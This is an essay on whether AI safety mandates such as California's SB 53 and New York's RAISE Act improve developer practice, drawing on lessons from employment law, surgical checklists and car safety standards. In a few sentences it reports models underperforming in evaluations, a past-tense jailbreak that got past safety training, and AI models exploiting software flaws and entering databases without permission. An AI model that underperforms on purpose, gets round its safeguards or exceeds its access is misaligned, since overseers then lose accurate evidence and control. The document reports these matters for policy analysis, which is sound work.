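# Regulatory pressure as a trigger for AI safety: what mandatory frameworks have and have not achieved

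## How a legal duty can change safety practice

Regulatory pressure in AI safety means using law to make companies that build AI take more care. Its main tool is the mandate, a legal duty with a penalty or other legal consequence for breach. California, New York, the European Union and others have passed mandates for AI developers in the past few years. People still dispute whether these mandates make developers safer or only improve their documentation.

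Few companies are at issue. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes huge amounts of data and computing power to train and can then run many different products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves "frontier" for the most capable of these. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which California law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten such companies, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

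### Safety practice inside a developer

The work starts with testing for dangerous abilities. Before a release, company staff or outside specialists check whether the new model could, say, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that companies need these tests to know which models call for protections, because protections are often expensive and can block useful work or slow a release.

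Safeguards limit what users can get out of a released model. A developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and may add a classifier, a second program that scans the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces part of a plan from one developer, Magic, that mentions both measures. But Magic writes only that it "may implement" output monitoring, and promises the full list of measures later. This loose wording starts to matter once a law requires a company to follow its own plan.

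Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests provides much less protection if the company's security is poor. Monitoring means that staff watch how people use the model after release, close criminals' accounts and record what goes wrong.

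Safety practice also depends on who has the authority to delay a release. Several developers have set conditions for release in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Someone still needs the authority to overrule the chief executive and stop a launch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. This authority is therefore probably the part of safety practice that a company under pressure finds hardest to keep.

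The same report describes the evidence on how well these measures work in practice as limited, partly because so few developers report incidents in a way that outsiders could count.

### From rule to result in five links

A mandate that reduces harm does so in steps. Legislators write a duty, and the company comes to expect enforcement. It then gives more money and internal authority to the people who work on safety, its practice changes, and harm falls. Susan Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, teaches a similar causal model that runs from the design of a policy through enforcement to a change in behaviour. For AI, it helps to treat the company's expectations and its budget as separate steps, because either can fail without the other.

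Larkfield, an invented company, is about to release a new model. Legislators are working on a bill that would require Larkfield to test whether each of its models can help people with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until its safeguards work.

Lobbyists may get the hold-back clause removed in committee, so that the final law only obliges Larkfield to publish a description of its tests. Larkfield can then legally release a model that failed them. Something like this happened in California. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state's frontier law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. A duty can also unintentionally leave out capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered models above a threshold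 of training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside it.

Suppose instead that the hold-back clause survives. The new model fails its test, and fixing the safeguards would take three months and cost Larkfield $40 million in sales. The fine for releasing anyway is $10 million, and Larkfield's lawyers put the chance of getting caught at one in ten. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out the decision in a simple model. A company that has made a plan carries it out only if

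M > −P₂,

where M is the company's net gain from carrying out the plan and P₂ is the expected penalty for leaving it on the shelf. Here M is −$40 million and P₂ is one tenth of $10 million, or $1 million, so Larkfield releases the model. Certain detection would not change the answer at that level of fine, since $10 million is still less than $40 million. A fine of $500 million at the same odds would, because it brings the expected penalty to $50 million.

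*Social licence and environmental protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) cites research in which some companies obeyed rules to avoid penalties and others because they took the rules as a guide to what society expects of them. Still, expected enforcement can drop to nothing for reasons that have little to do with the company, as is now happening in Colorado. An April 2026 court order leaves the state's AI statute in place but bars the attorney general from opening any enforcement action or investigation under it until 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law (Legal 500, *Automated Decisions*, 2026). The challenger need not file that request until after Colorado adopts its final regulations.

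At the third link, Larkfield does expect enforcement, and it responds by hiring three lawyers and someone to write the reports. The testing team still has four people and gets each model a week before launch, and its head still has no power to stop anything. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier studies, found that safety and ethics staff in the wider industry often had to work to the product teams' timetable and budget, which left time only for surface-level checks.

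Alternatively, the testing team might get its staff and a full month, and find a serious problem, only for the executives to read the report, file it, and release the model on the planned date. The fourth link has then broken, but outsiders can't easily tell because every document the law requires exists. This is called symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts policies, roles and documents that satisfy a rule without changing the underlying conduct or risk. Scholars of employment and privacy law described the pattern well before AI developers had such rules to follow. It can happen without bad faith, because a team with too little time will do only what the paperwork requires, whatever its members believe.

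The fifth link can fail even if Larkfield does everything right. Its tests may miss the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers models that did worse in an evaluation than they did elsewhere, and researchers who got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A thief may also copy the weights, or the harm may come from a different developer that the law does not reach. In that last case, Larkfield's practice has improved but the public is no safer from that threat.

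The links can also operate before a law takes effect. Companies may change their behaviour because they expect a rule that nobody yet enforces, which is called an anticipation effect. Deng and colleagues report that many of the studies they reviewed found this effect, with the prospect of regulation leading companies to write internal policies, create jobs and set money aside. New York has given developers good reason to prepare early. Its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, starts on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state has already opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

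Simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading because developers may act before a law takes effect. If a developer doubled its testing staff in 2026 because it saw the New York law coming, a comparison of 2026 with 2027 would show no change, even though the law had caused an improvement. It is just as easy to credit the law with hiring that the developer had planned anyway.

### Four kinds of rule

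Legislators can write a safety duty in four basic ways, and many laws combine them.

- A product standard fixes a device, limit or test result that every product must meet. Every new car must have seat belts.
- A management-based rule makes a company analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. A sausage factory must work out where bacteria could get in, set its own limits for those steps and keep records.
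- A disclosure rule makes a company publish or report information without fixing how safe it must be. A restaurant chain prints the calories on its menu.
- Prior approval means that nobody may sell or use a product until an authority permits it. A pharmacy cannot stock a new medicine before the drug regulator has licensed it.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind of rule for a problem depends on how easily the government can measure the harm and how similar the companies are, both to each other and over time. If officials can measure the harm, they can set a limit on it and let companies choose how to meet it. If the companies all work in much the same way and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe the method. If neither is true, there is a good case for making companies write their own plans, since they know far more about their operations than officials do.

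Frontier AI looks like that last situation. Developers cannot yet give reliable, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm, and the best systems change from month to month while major laws take years. Legislators have therefore, understandably, leaned towards requiring plans and disclosure. But an official who cannot measure the result will also struggle to tell a good plan from a weak one, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that without adequate oversight, companies will probably not carry out costly plans in a way that serves the public.

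Disclosure rules can push managers to behave better, by embarrassing or alerting them, or they can inform people outside the company. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, strongly emphasizes the second purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the law as a response to a dilemma: legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and legislators who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. It could do that even if no developer changed its safety practice in the first year, but it would then fail if judged by whether harm falls, so people who disagree about whether the law works are sometimes applying different tests.

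As of December 2026, the main AI mandates in force include New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools (enforced since July 2023), China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (August 2023), the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (August 2025), California's SB 53 (January 2026) and South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The duties in Colorado's replacement AI law begin at the same time. At the federal level, the United States still relies largely on voluntary measures, and Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that no congressional bill with mandatory duties has become law.

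### Other forces that change practice

Companies also improve their safety practice for reasons unrelated to a mandate. Any claim that a law worked depends on what would have happened without it, and at least five other forces would still have been acting on the company.

Accidents make it especially hard to tell what a law achieved, because they tend to lead to both the law and the improvement. In 1984 a disaster at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American regulators began work on new rules, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted one on hazardous chemical processes in 1992. But plant managers had also heard about Bhopal. If American plants became safer in the 1990s, some of that may have come from the rule and some from managers worrying for eight years about a similar accident.

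Lawsuits influence companies through the threat of damages. For AI, those damages are hard to estimate because a victim may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for it. Customers can put pressure on companies more directly. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, management supported work on making AI systems explain their outputs once customers asked for it. Staff can argue, refuse, resign or take their concerns outside the company. The law also plays a part in staff pressure, since SB 53 includes protections for whistleblowers.

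Reputation is the fifth, and its strength seems to vary a lot. Gunningham and colleagues studied pulp and paper manufacturers, and use the term "social licence" for the demands that the public places on a company "whether or not those expectations are embodied in law". *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, a study of 110 small manufacturers, was less hopeful, finding that social pressure was generally weak and ordinary regulation remained essential. Frontier developers are famous and closely watched, so they may feel more of this pressure than a small factory does, but this is a guess. Deng and colleagues list frontier developers among the companies that researchers still need to study. They also report that people who do this work worry that arguments from profit and brand tend to produce surface-level compliance, which a company can use to satisfy customers as easily as a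 regulator.

Governments rarely try to separate a law's effects from other causes of change. The Food Standards Agency's *Good Practice Regulatory Change* cites a 2021 finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that fewer than a quarter of its member states systematically check whether their regulations achieve their aims. With AI, the possible causes have also come close together. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recount that within about a year of SB 53's passage, AI models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A developer that tightened its security in the autumn of 2026 may have been responding to the new law, to these incidents, or to both.

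## Telling a safety gain from a compliance document

A company can prove that it wrote a safety plan by publishing it. Proving that the plan made anyone safer is much harder, so anyone judging a mandate should first sort the evidence by what it can show. Four levels are enough, and the top one depends on what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual).

| Level | What the evidence shows | Data needed |
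|---|---|---|
| 1. Document | The company has the plan, policy or report that the law requires | The document and its date |
| 2. Content | The document would reduce the risk if people followed it | The full text, a standard to compare it with, and an expert reader from outside the company |
| 3. Conduct | People at the company do what the document describes | Internal records, staff interviews, and inspections or tests by someone the company cannot steer |
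| 4. Harm | Less harm occurred than would have occurred without the law | Counts of harm before and after, plus a comparison group or another estimate of the counterfactual |

Larkfield, the invented developer, must test whether its models give help with biological weapons. Its published testing plan is document evidence. A biosecurity expert's finding that the plan names the tests, the pass mark and the person who can stop a launch would be content evidence. Researchers have scored real developers' safety frameworks in roughly this way. Test logs from before the launch would be conduct evidence, as would an email in which the head of testing blocked a release. For harm evidence, someone would have to count the attacks carried out with a model's help and estimate how many there would have been without the law.

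Someone judging a mandate should first name the harm the law is meant to reduce and the conduct that is supposed to reduce it, then find the best evidence at each level and check who collected it. Because of the anticipation effect, the "before" figures should predate companies' expectation of the law. If the only evidence is documents, it shows only that the law has produced documents. This doesn't mean the law has failed, since nobody may have checked the conduct yet.

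Evidence of conduct in AI comes mostly from what staff tell researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and two used controlled experiments.

### Why paperwork passes for safety

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, developed the main theory of symbolic compliance by studying American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the law meant and how to measure their compliance, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman followed personnel practices at 52 organisations and concluded that the new laws made arbitrary treatment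 of staff look illegitimate, which encouraged employers to adopt formal procedures.

Edelman's theory also covers the courts. Employers set up complaint procedures, equal opportunity offices and written policies, and these spread until people associate them with obeying the law. Lawyers then present them as a defence, and judges start to treat their existence as proof that the employer did not discriminate. She called this "legal endogeneity" because the companies the law is supposed to control help decide what it means.

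*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It looked for deference, defined as a judge using a company's policy or procedure as evidence that the company had not discriminated, without examining whether the policy or procedure worked. Deference became more common over time. In the lower federal courts, it rose from between 20 and 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35 percent by 1999 (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*).

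One example is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer's complaint procedure required the employee to report first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The policy also gave her no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and her co-authors then found that each policy or procedure a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. When the judge examined the policy and found it adequate, the drop was about 70 percent. An unexamined policy thus helped an employer in court nearly as much as a good one. Krieger and her colleagues concede that some judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. But the link was strongest among liberal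 judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it is unlikely that judges were only looking for an excuse.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, found something similar in privacy law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products to argue that people mistake training sessions, audits and paper trails for real protection. A critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) calls it a "false conclusion" that privacy assessments aren't working. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, accepts much of Waldman's critique but thinks many company privacy programmes are generally a good thing (TeachPrivacy, *Ari Waldman Interview*). Waldman's interviews don't settle this disagreement, because they can show how companies go about compliance but not how much worse privacy would be without the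 laws.

A common reply to both scholars is that a policy adopted for show can gain force later if staff, judges or journalists hold the company to its text. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, lists as an open question the conditions under which symbolic structures might become effective.

The court opinions contain a partial answer. In a 1986 case, Mississippi Power & Light defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against employing relatives, since her husband also worked there. The judge read the policy and found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway. The written policy helped her win. Krieger and her co-authors also cite research finding that agreements that held companies to goals and timetables brought in more women and minority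 managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

This suggests that a document has more force when it makes a specific promise that an outsider can check. If Larkfield's plan commits it to hold back any model that fails a named test, a whistleblower or prosecutor can use that sentence against the company. They can't do much with a plan that only lists measures the company "may" take. Anyone who defends a weak-looking mandate on these grounds should be able to point, after a few years, to cases where somebody used the paperwork to change a decision.

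### A trial of workplace inspections

There is good evidence that some safety enforcement reduces harm, but such evidence is hard to get because inspectors often visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong. An inspected factory may look more dangerous than an uninspected one only because its accidents prompted the inspection, or it may seem to improve only because a normal year followed an unusually bad one. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

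California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem for some of its inspections by choosing workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked. According to the Department of Labor's summary of the paper, they measured how each group changed over time, so that a trend affecting all workplaces would not count as an effect of inspection.

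Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

Injury costs fell by a much larger percentage than the number of injuries, which makes it less likely that inspected firms simply reported fewer injuries. A firm that wanted to hide injuries would find the minor ones easiest to hide, so its costs would fall by a smaller percentage than its injury count.

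Both groups in the trial had to follow the same safety rules, so the 9% measures the added effect of an inspection and doesn't show what the rules themselves achieve. It may also understate the value of the inspection programme, because uninspected firms knew that the agency could have picked them, and some may have taken more care.

Legislators could borrow the method for AI, though with difficulty, because there are too few frontier developers to split into two useful groups. A regulator could instead choose at random which model releases to examine closely and compare them with the releases it left alone. A developer that expected an examination might take more care with all its releases, which would be good for safety but would make the effect of the examinations harder to measure.

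### The surgical checklist in Ontario

A surgical safety practice did very well in a pilot but seemed to do little once a government pushed every hospital to adopt it. The practice is a 19-item checklist, written by the World Health Organization, that surgical teams confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient, has given antibiotics in the past hour and has counted the sponges.

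Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Each hospital had a local leader for the project, support from management and a full-time data collector, and the researchers visited every site. Ontario took a lighter approach with a disclosure rule. From July 2010, the province required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations at each hospital before it introduced a checklist with three months afterwards.

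| | WHO pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The gap has several possible explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

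Hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' compliance figures in an editorial. Urbach's team cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory but completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Death rates there fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole list. But teams may well skip steps when a patient is very ill, so part of that difference probably reflects how sick the patients were.

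Alternatively, the hospitals may have lacked training. Apart from the WHO pilot, the studies with large benefits had combined a checklist with team training or a much broader safety system, and Ontario did not require team training. However, 97 of the hospitals told the researchers that they had run some kind of educational programme or special effort to introduce the checklist, which weakens this explanation. Those programmes may have been thin, but nobody measured that.

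The pilot's results may also overstate the benefit. It had no control group, and its staff knew that researchers were studying them, which can improve performance for a while (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues reply that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room. In their data, though, the share of patients at one hospital who received all six tracked safety steps barely changed, from 94.1% before the checklist to 94.2% after it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps can't explain that drop, but better teamwork, extra attention or luck could. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a wider debate over whether the pilot's gains came from the list or from the change in culture around it.

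Ontario's patients also had less to gain. Most had day surgery, compared with about a tenth in the pilot, and few people die after day surgery. But even among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could easily be chance.

The checklist may have helped a little. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This rules out a benefit as large as the pilot's, but if the measured fall is real, it amounts to about six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which is worthwhile for such a cheap measure. "No significant effect" is therefore a poor summary if it leads a health minister to drop the checklist.

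Several people who had helped introduce the checklist said in an article on Longwoods that the study's methods troubled them and that they worried its publication would harm patients. Urbach's team subtitled its 2014 paper, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?"

Both explanations are probably partly true, but how much each contributed is unknown because Ontario had no independent record of what happened in its operating rooms. The hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves and knew the province would publish it, so although it described what teams did, it deserved little more trust than a document. Outsiders watching a random sample of operations could have shown whether teams were skipping the checks or doing them properly with little benefit.

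### When serious incidents are rare

Ontario had enough deaths after surgery to count, but serious AI incidents are far rarer, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

Suppose such incidents happen twice a year on average, and a new law cuts this to once a year. An analyst compares the years before the law with an equal number of years after it. By the usual standards, the analyst accepts a 1 in 20 risk of seeing a change that isn't there (the 5% level) and wants a 4 in 5 chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). Haynes and his colleagues used the same settings to plan their pilot.

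If incidents occur independently, the count for any period varies by chance, and it varies more when the average is higher. Taking the square root of the count roughly removes this complication, because the square root has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the average. With T years on each side, the analyst expects 2T incidents before the law and T after it. The expected difference between the square roots is

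√(2T) − √T = (1.414 − 1) × √T = 0.414√T.

Each side adds a variance of ¼, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(¼ + ¼) = 0.707.

To count as significant at the 5% level, the difference has to reach 1.96 standard deviations. To get past that line four times in five, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher. So the analyst needs

0.414√T = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.707 = 1.98,

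which gives √T = 4.78 and T ≈ 23.

The comparison needs about 23 years on each side, or 46 in total, to confirm that a law halved the number of serious incidents. One good year is very weak evidence, because even if the law had no effect and the average stayed at two, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one incident or none in the following year. Smaller effects take much longer to confirm. If the law achieved only the 9% reduction that the California inspections did, the same formula gives more than 900 years on each side. It helped that Levine and his co-authors could study hundreds of workplaces with many injuries.

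In practice, the AI comparison would be even harder. Incidents can cluster because several may exploit the same flaw, which adds to the random variation. Over 23 years, the models and the number of users would change greatly, so the analyst would need a rate, such as incidents per million hours of use, and someone would have to record those hours. A law that requires companies to report incidents will also tend to raise the count at first, even if it makes incidents less common.

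A legislator who waits for statistical proof of fewer catastrophes will therefore wait for decades.

### Earlier signs and how companies can game them

Near misses are the most obvious substitute for serious incidents, because there are more of them. If a law halved the rate of an event that happened 20 times a year, the same calculation would need a little over two years of data from before the law and the same from after. For AI, a near miss might be an intruder who reached the systems holding a model's weights but failed to copy them. But companies usually decide what counts as a near miss. A developer can lower its count by calling the next one a routine fault, and a careful developer will find more near misses than a careless one because it looks harder. The count is only useful if the definition stays fixed and outsiders can search the underlying logs.

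Conduct can also serve as a proxy for harm when separate research has linked the two. In the checklist pilot, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Earlier studies had found that correct antibiotic use cuts surgical wound infections by 33 to 88%, so a hospital that improved on this measure very likely prevented some infections, even if it had too few patients to prove it. Few links between conduct and harm are this well established in AI safety. Strict limits on who can copy a model's weights probably reduce theft, but no one has measured by how much. Companies can also game conduct measures by filling in the records without doing the work, or by choosing a lenient auditor, a problem studied in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

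Test results measure the danger more directly. Outsiders could give each new model the same range of harmful requests and record how often its safeguards fail. If the failure rate drops after a law takes effect, and drops more among the developers the law covers, that is fairly good evidence of an improvement. A developer can distort the results by training the model to refuse the exact requests in the test, or by submitting a more cautious version than the one it sells. Testers can make this harder by keeping some requests secret, replacing them regularly and buying access as ordinary customers.

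Staffing and time are easier to count. An official can ask how many people test models, how many days they get before a launch, and whether the head of testing can stop the launch. The answers show whether the company is spending anything on safety, which a written plan does not. But the numbers are easy to inflate. Larkfield could move 20 engineers into a "safety" department without changing their work, or give its testers a month with an early version of the model and a day with the final one.

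The most convincing sign of a safety gain is a decision that cost the company money. If Larkfield's testers find a dangerous ability and the company gives up three months of sales to fix it, it has done something a company interested only in paperwork would avoid. But companies delay products for many reasons, and one already behind schedule can easily say the delay was for safety. An investigator should therefore ask for the date of the failed test, the launch date planned before the test, and the changes engineers made to the model afterward.

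## Rules that set a product standard: cars and exhaust emissions

The best evidence that a mandate can save lives on a large scale comes from American cars. Road deaths are common enough to count, and the federal government has data on every fatal crash since 1975. Carmakers also had to meet product standards, so an official could test a car without reading the manufacturer's safety plan.

### The long fight over the airbag

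In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which told the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards "stated in objective terms". The first set took effect in January 1968 and covered parts such as steering columns, windscreens, brakes and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now administers the standards.

Standard 208 at first required only that every car have seat belts. Too few people wore them, so in 1969 the department proposed "passive restraints", which work without the occupant having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and move into place when it shuts. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) counted about 60 official notices as one administration after another imposed, changed and withdrew the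 requirement.

The first version of the rule failed because drivers opposed it. For 1974 and 1975 models, the department let carmakers fit ordinary belts with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, the public hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. Two years later, Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint rule. He thought the devices were feasible and affordable, but he expected people to resist them too. His successor brought the rule back in 1977, and the first cars had to comply in model year 1982.

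In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the rule again. NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags, but by then carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave off. The agency decided that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little.

Insurers, led by State Farm, challenged the repeal and won. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. If one of two permitted devices doesn't work, an agency should at least consider requiring the other. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, quotes the Court's remark that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". The Court ordered NHTSA to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order anyone to fit airbags.

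In 1984 the department issued a new rule, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as a four-year phase-in from September 1986. The rule still let carmakers choose the device, and the industry still had a chance to avoid the requirement. According to The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, the requirement would lapse if state seat belt laws came to cover two thirds of the population.

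Most carmakers chose the cheap option, automatic belts. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* (Kahane, 2015), a NHTSA report, records that 91% of the cars with automatic protection in the first year had them. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 253 parked cars with the three-point version and found that in over 99% of them someone had unbuckled the belt, which turned it into an ordinary one. So a product standard can also produce symbolic compliance, and NHTSA's 1981 concern about detachable belts was correct for this design. Motorised shoulder belts did better, and a 1991 survey found that over 90% of people used them.

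Customers then started asking for airbags. Chrysler committed to them in 1988, even though its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had earlier dismissed them. By model year 1997 every new car had two, one year before the law required it and 28 years after the first proposal. The rule probably deserves credit for getting airbags back into production, since no carmaker had offered one on a new car between 1976 and 1983, but less credit for their later spread to every new car.

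### Good in the test, less good on the road

Airbags were also much less effective than NHTSA had predicted. In 1977 it estimated that they would cut an unbelted person's risk of dying by 40%. Once it had data from enough real crashes, it found that they cut drivers' risk by about 12%.

The forecast relied too heavily on the test. Airbags protected dummies in 35 mph crashes into a barrier, so NHTSA's analysts assumed airbags would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes up to that speed. In the early 1980s two analysts each reviewed about 800 real deaths and concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in roughly three quarters of them. Some people had hit the side of the car, for example, and others had been thrown out through a door or window.

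Some early airbags killed people. The official test used an unbelted dummy, and a bag that can catch an unbelted adult must inflate quickly, often at 200 mph or more. For a baby in a rear-facing seat in the front of the car, these bags multiplied the risk of death in a head-on impact by about five and a half. Kahane estimates that they caused a net 188 extra deaths among child passengers from 1993 to 2012. NHTSA allowed a gentler test in 1997, and from 2003 carmakers phased in bags that stay folded or inflate softly when a child is in the seat.

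Still, airbags saved an estimated 2,930 lives in 2012 alone. The standard did much more good than harm, but who got hurt depended on its details.

### How NHTSA counted 613,501 lives

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He starts with separate studies of each device, which compare cars built just before and just after carmakers added it.

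Imagine 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in direct frontal collisions with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 equipment. A steering column that collapses on impact would have cut deaths in such crashes by 12.1%. Three-point belts would have cut the remainder by 42%, and airbags would have cut what was left by another 25.3%:

1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381.

Kahane does this calculation in reverse, starting with the actual deaths in each year. He looks up what equipment each car had, then estimates how many people would have died without it, removing the devices one at a time, newest first. If 381 people died in cars with all three devices, about 1,000 would have died without them, so the devices saved 619 lives. He admits that this involves "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the 619 people.

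Seat belts account for more than half of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012. The yearly figure rose fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to over 11,000, because states had begun to require people to wear the belts that carmakers had been fitting for years. Much of the benefit of this product standard therefore depended on a second set of laws aimed at drivers.

The total overstates what regulation achieved. It includes devices that carmakers fitted before any rule required them, and some that NHTSA has never required, such as the pretensioners that tighten a seat belt in a crash. Kahane also assumes that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars, but concedes that the public might instead have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing.

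His report does separate vehicle technology from everything else. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Better equipment, including greater belt use, would alone have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level. Safer roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and changes in who drives would alone have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives 19% of the 1960 risk, which matches the 81% fall.

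### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The best-known objection is that drivers offset the added safety by taking more risks. Drivers choose a speed by weighing the time saved against the danger, so if a crash becomes less likely to kill them, they have more reason to go faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace this "offset hypothesis" to work by Lave and Weber in 1970. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, applied it to the first federal standards and reported evidence of some increase in risk-taking.

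Peltzman's more radical conclusion was that fatalities did not fall at all, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. He argued that people inside cars became safer, but more pedestrians and others outside them died.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, replied that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, re-examined the trends over time and found some offsetting, but the direct effects of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. Offsetting behaviour is plausible, and it isn't limited to driving. Winston and colleagues cite research in which parents took fewer precautions with cigarette lighters that had a child-safety device.

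Kahane's figures alone can't settle this. One of NHTSA's airbag studies compared how often drivers and front passengers died in cars where only the driver had an airbag. If drivers with airbags took more risks, their passengers would die more often too, and the ratio of driver to passenger deaths would hardly change. The 12% therefore measures the effect of an airbag once a crash happens, and provides almost no evidence about whether airbags lead to more crashes.

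The figures show why Peltzman would have found the standards' effect hard to detect. In 1972 most cars on the road were older than the standards, and Kahane estimates that safety equipment was preventing only about 5% of potential deaths. An effect that small is easy to miss in national statistics, especially when a huge generation of teenagers has just started driving.

By 2012 the equipment should have cut the risk by 56%. If worse driving had cancelled all of that, roads, medicine, drink-driving laws and other factors would have had to reduce deaths per mile by the full 81% on their own. That is hard to believe, though worse driving probably offset some of the benefit.

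### A limit nobody could meet yet

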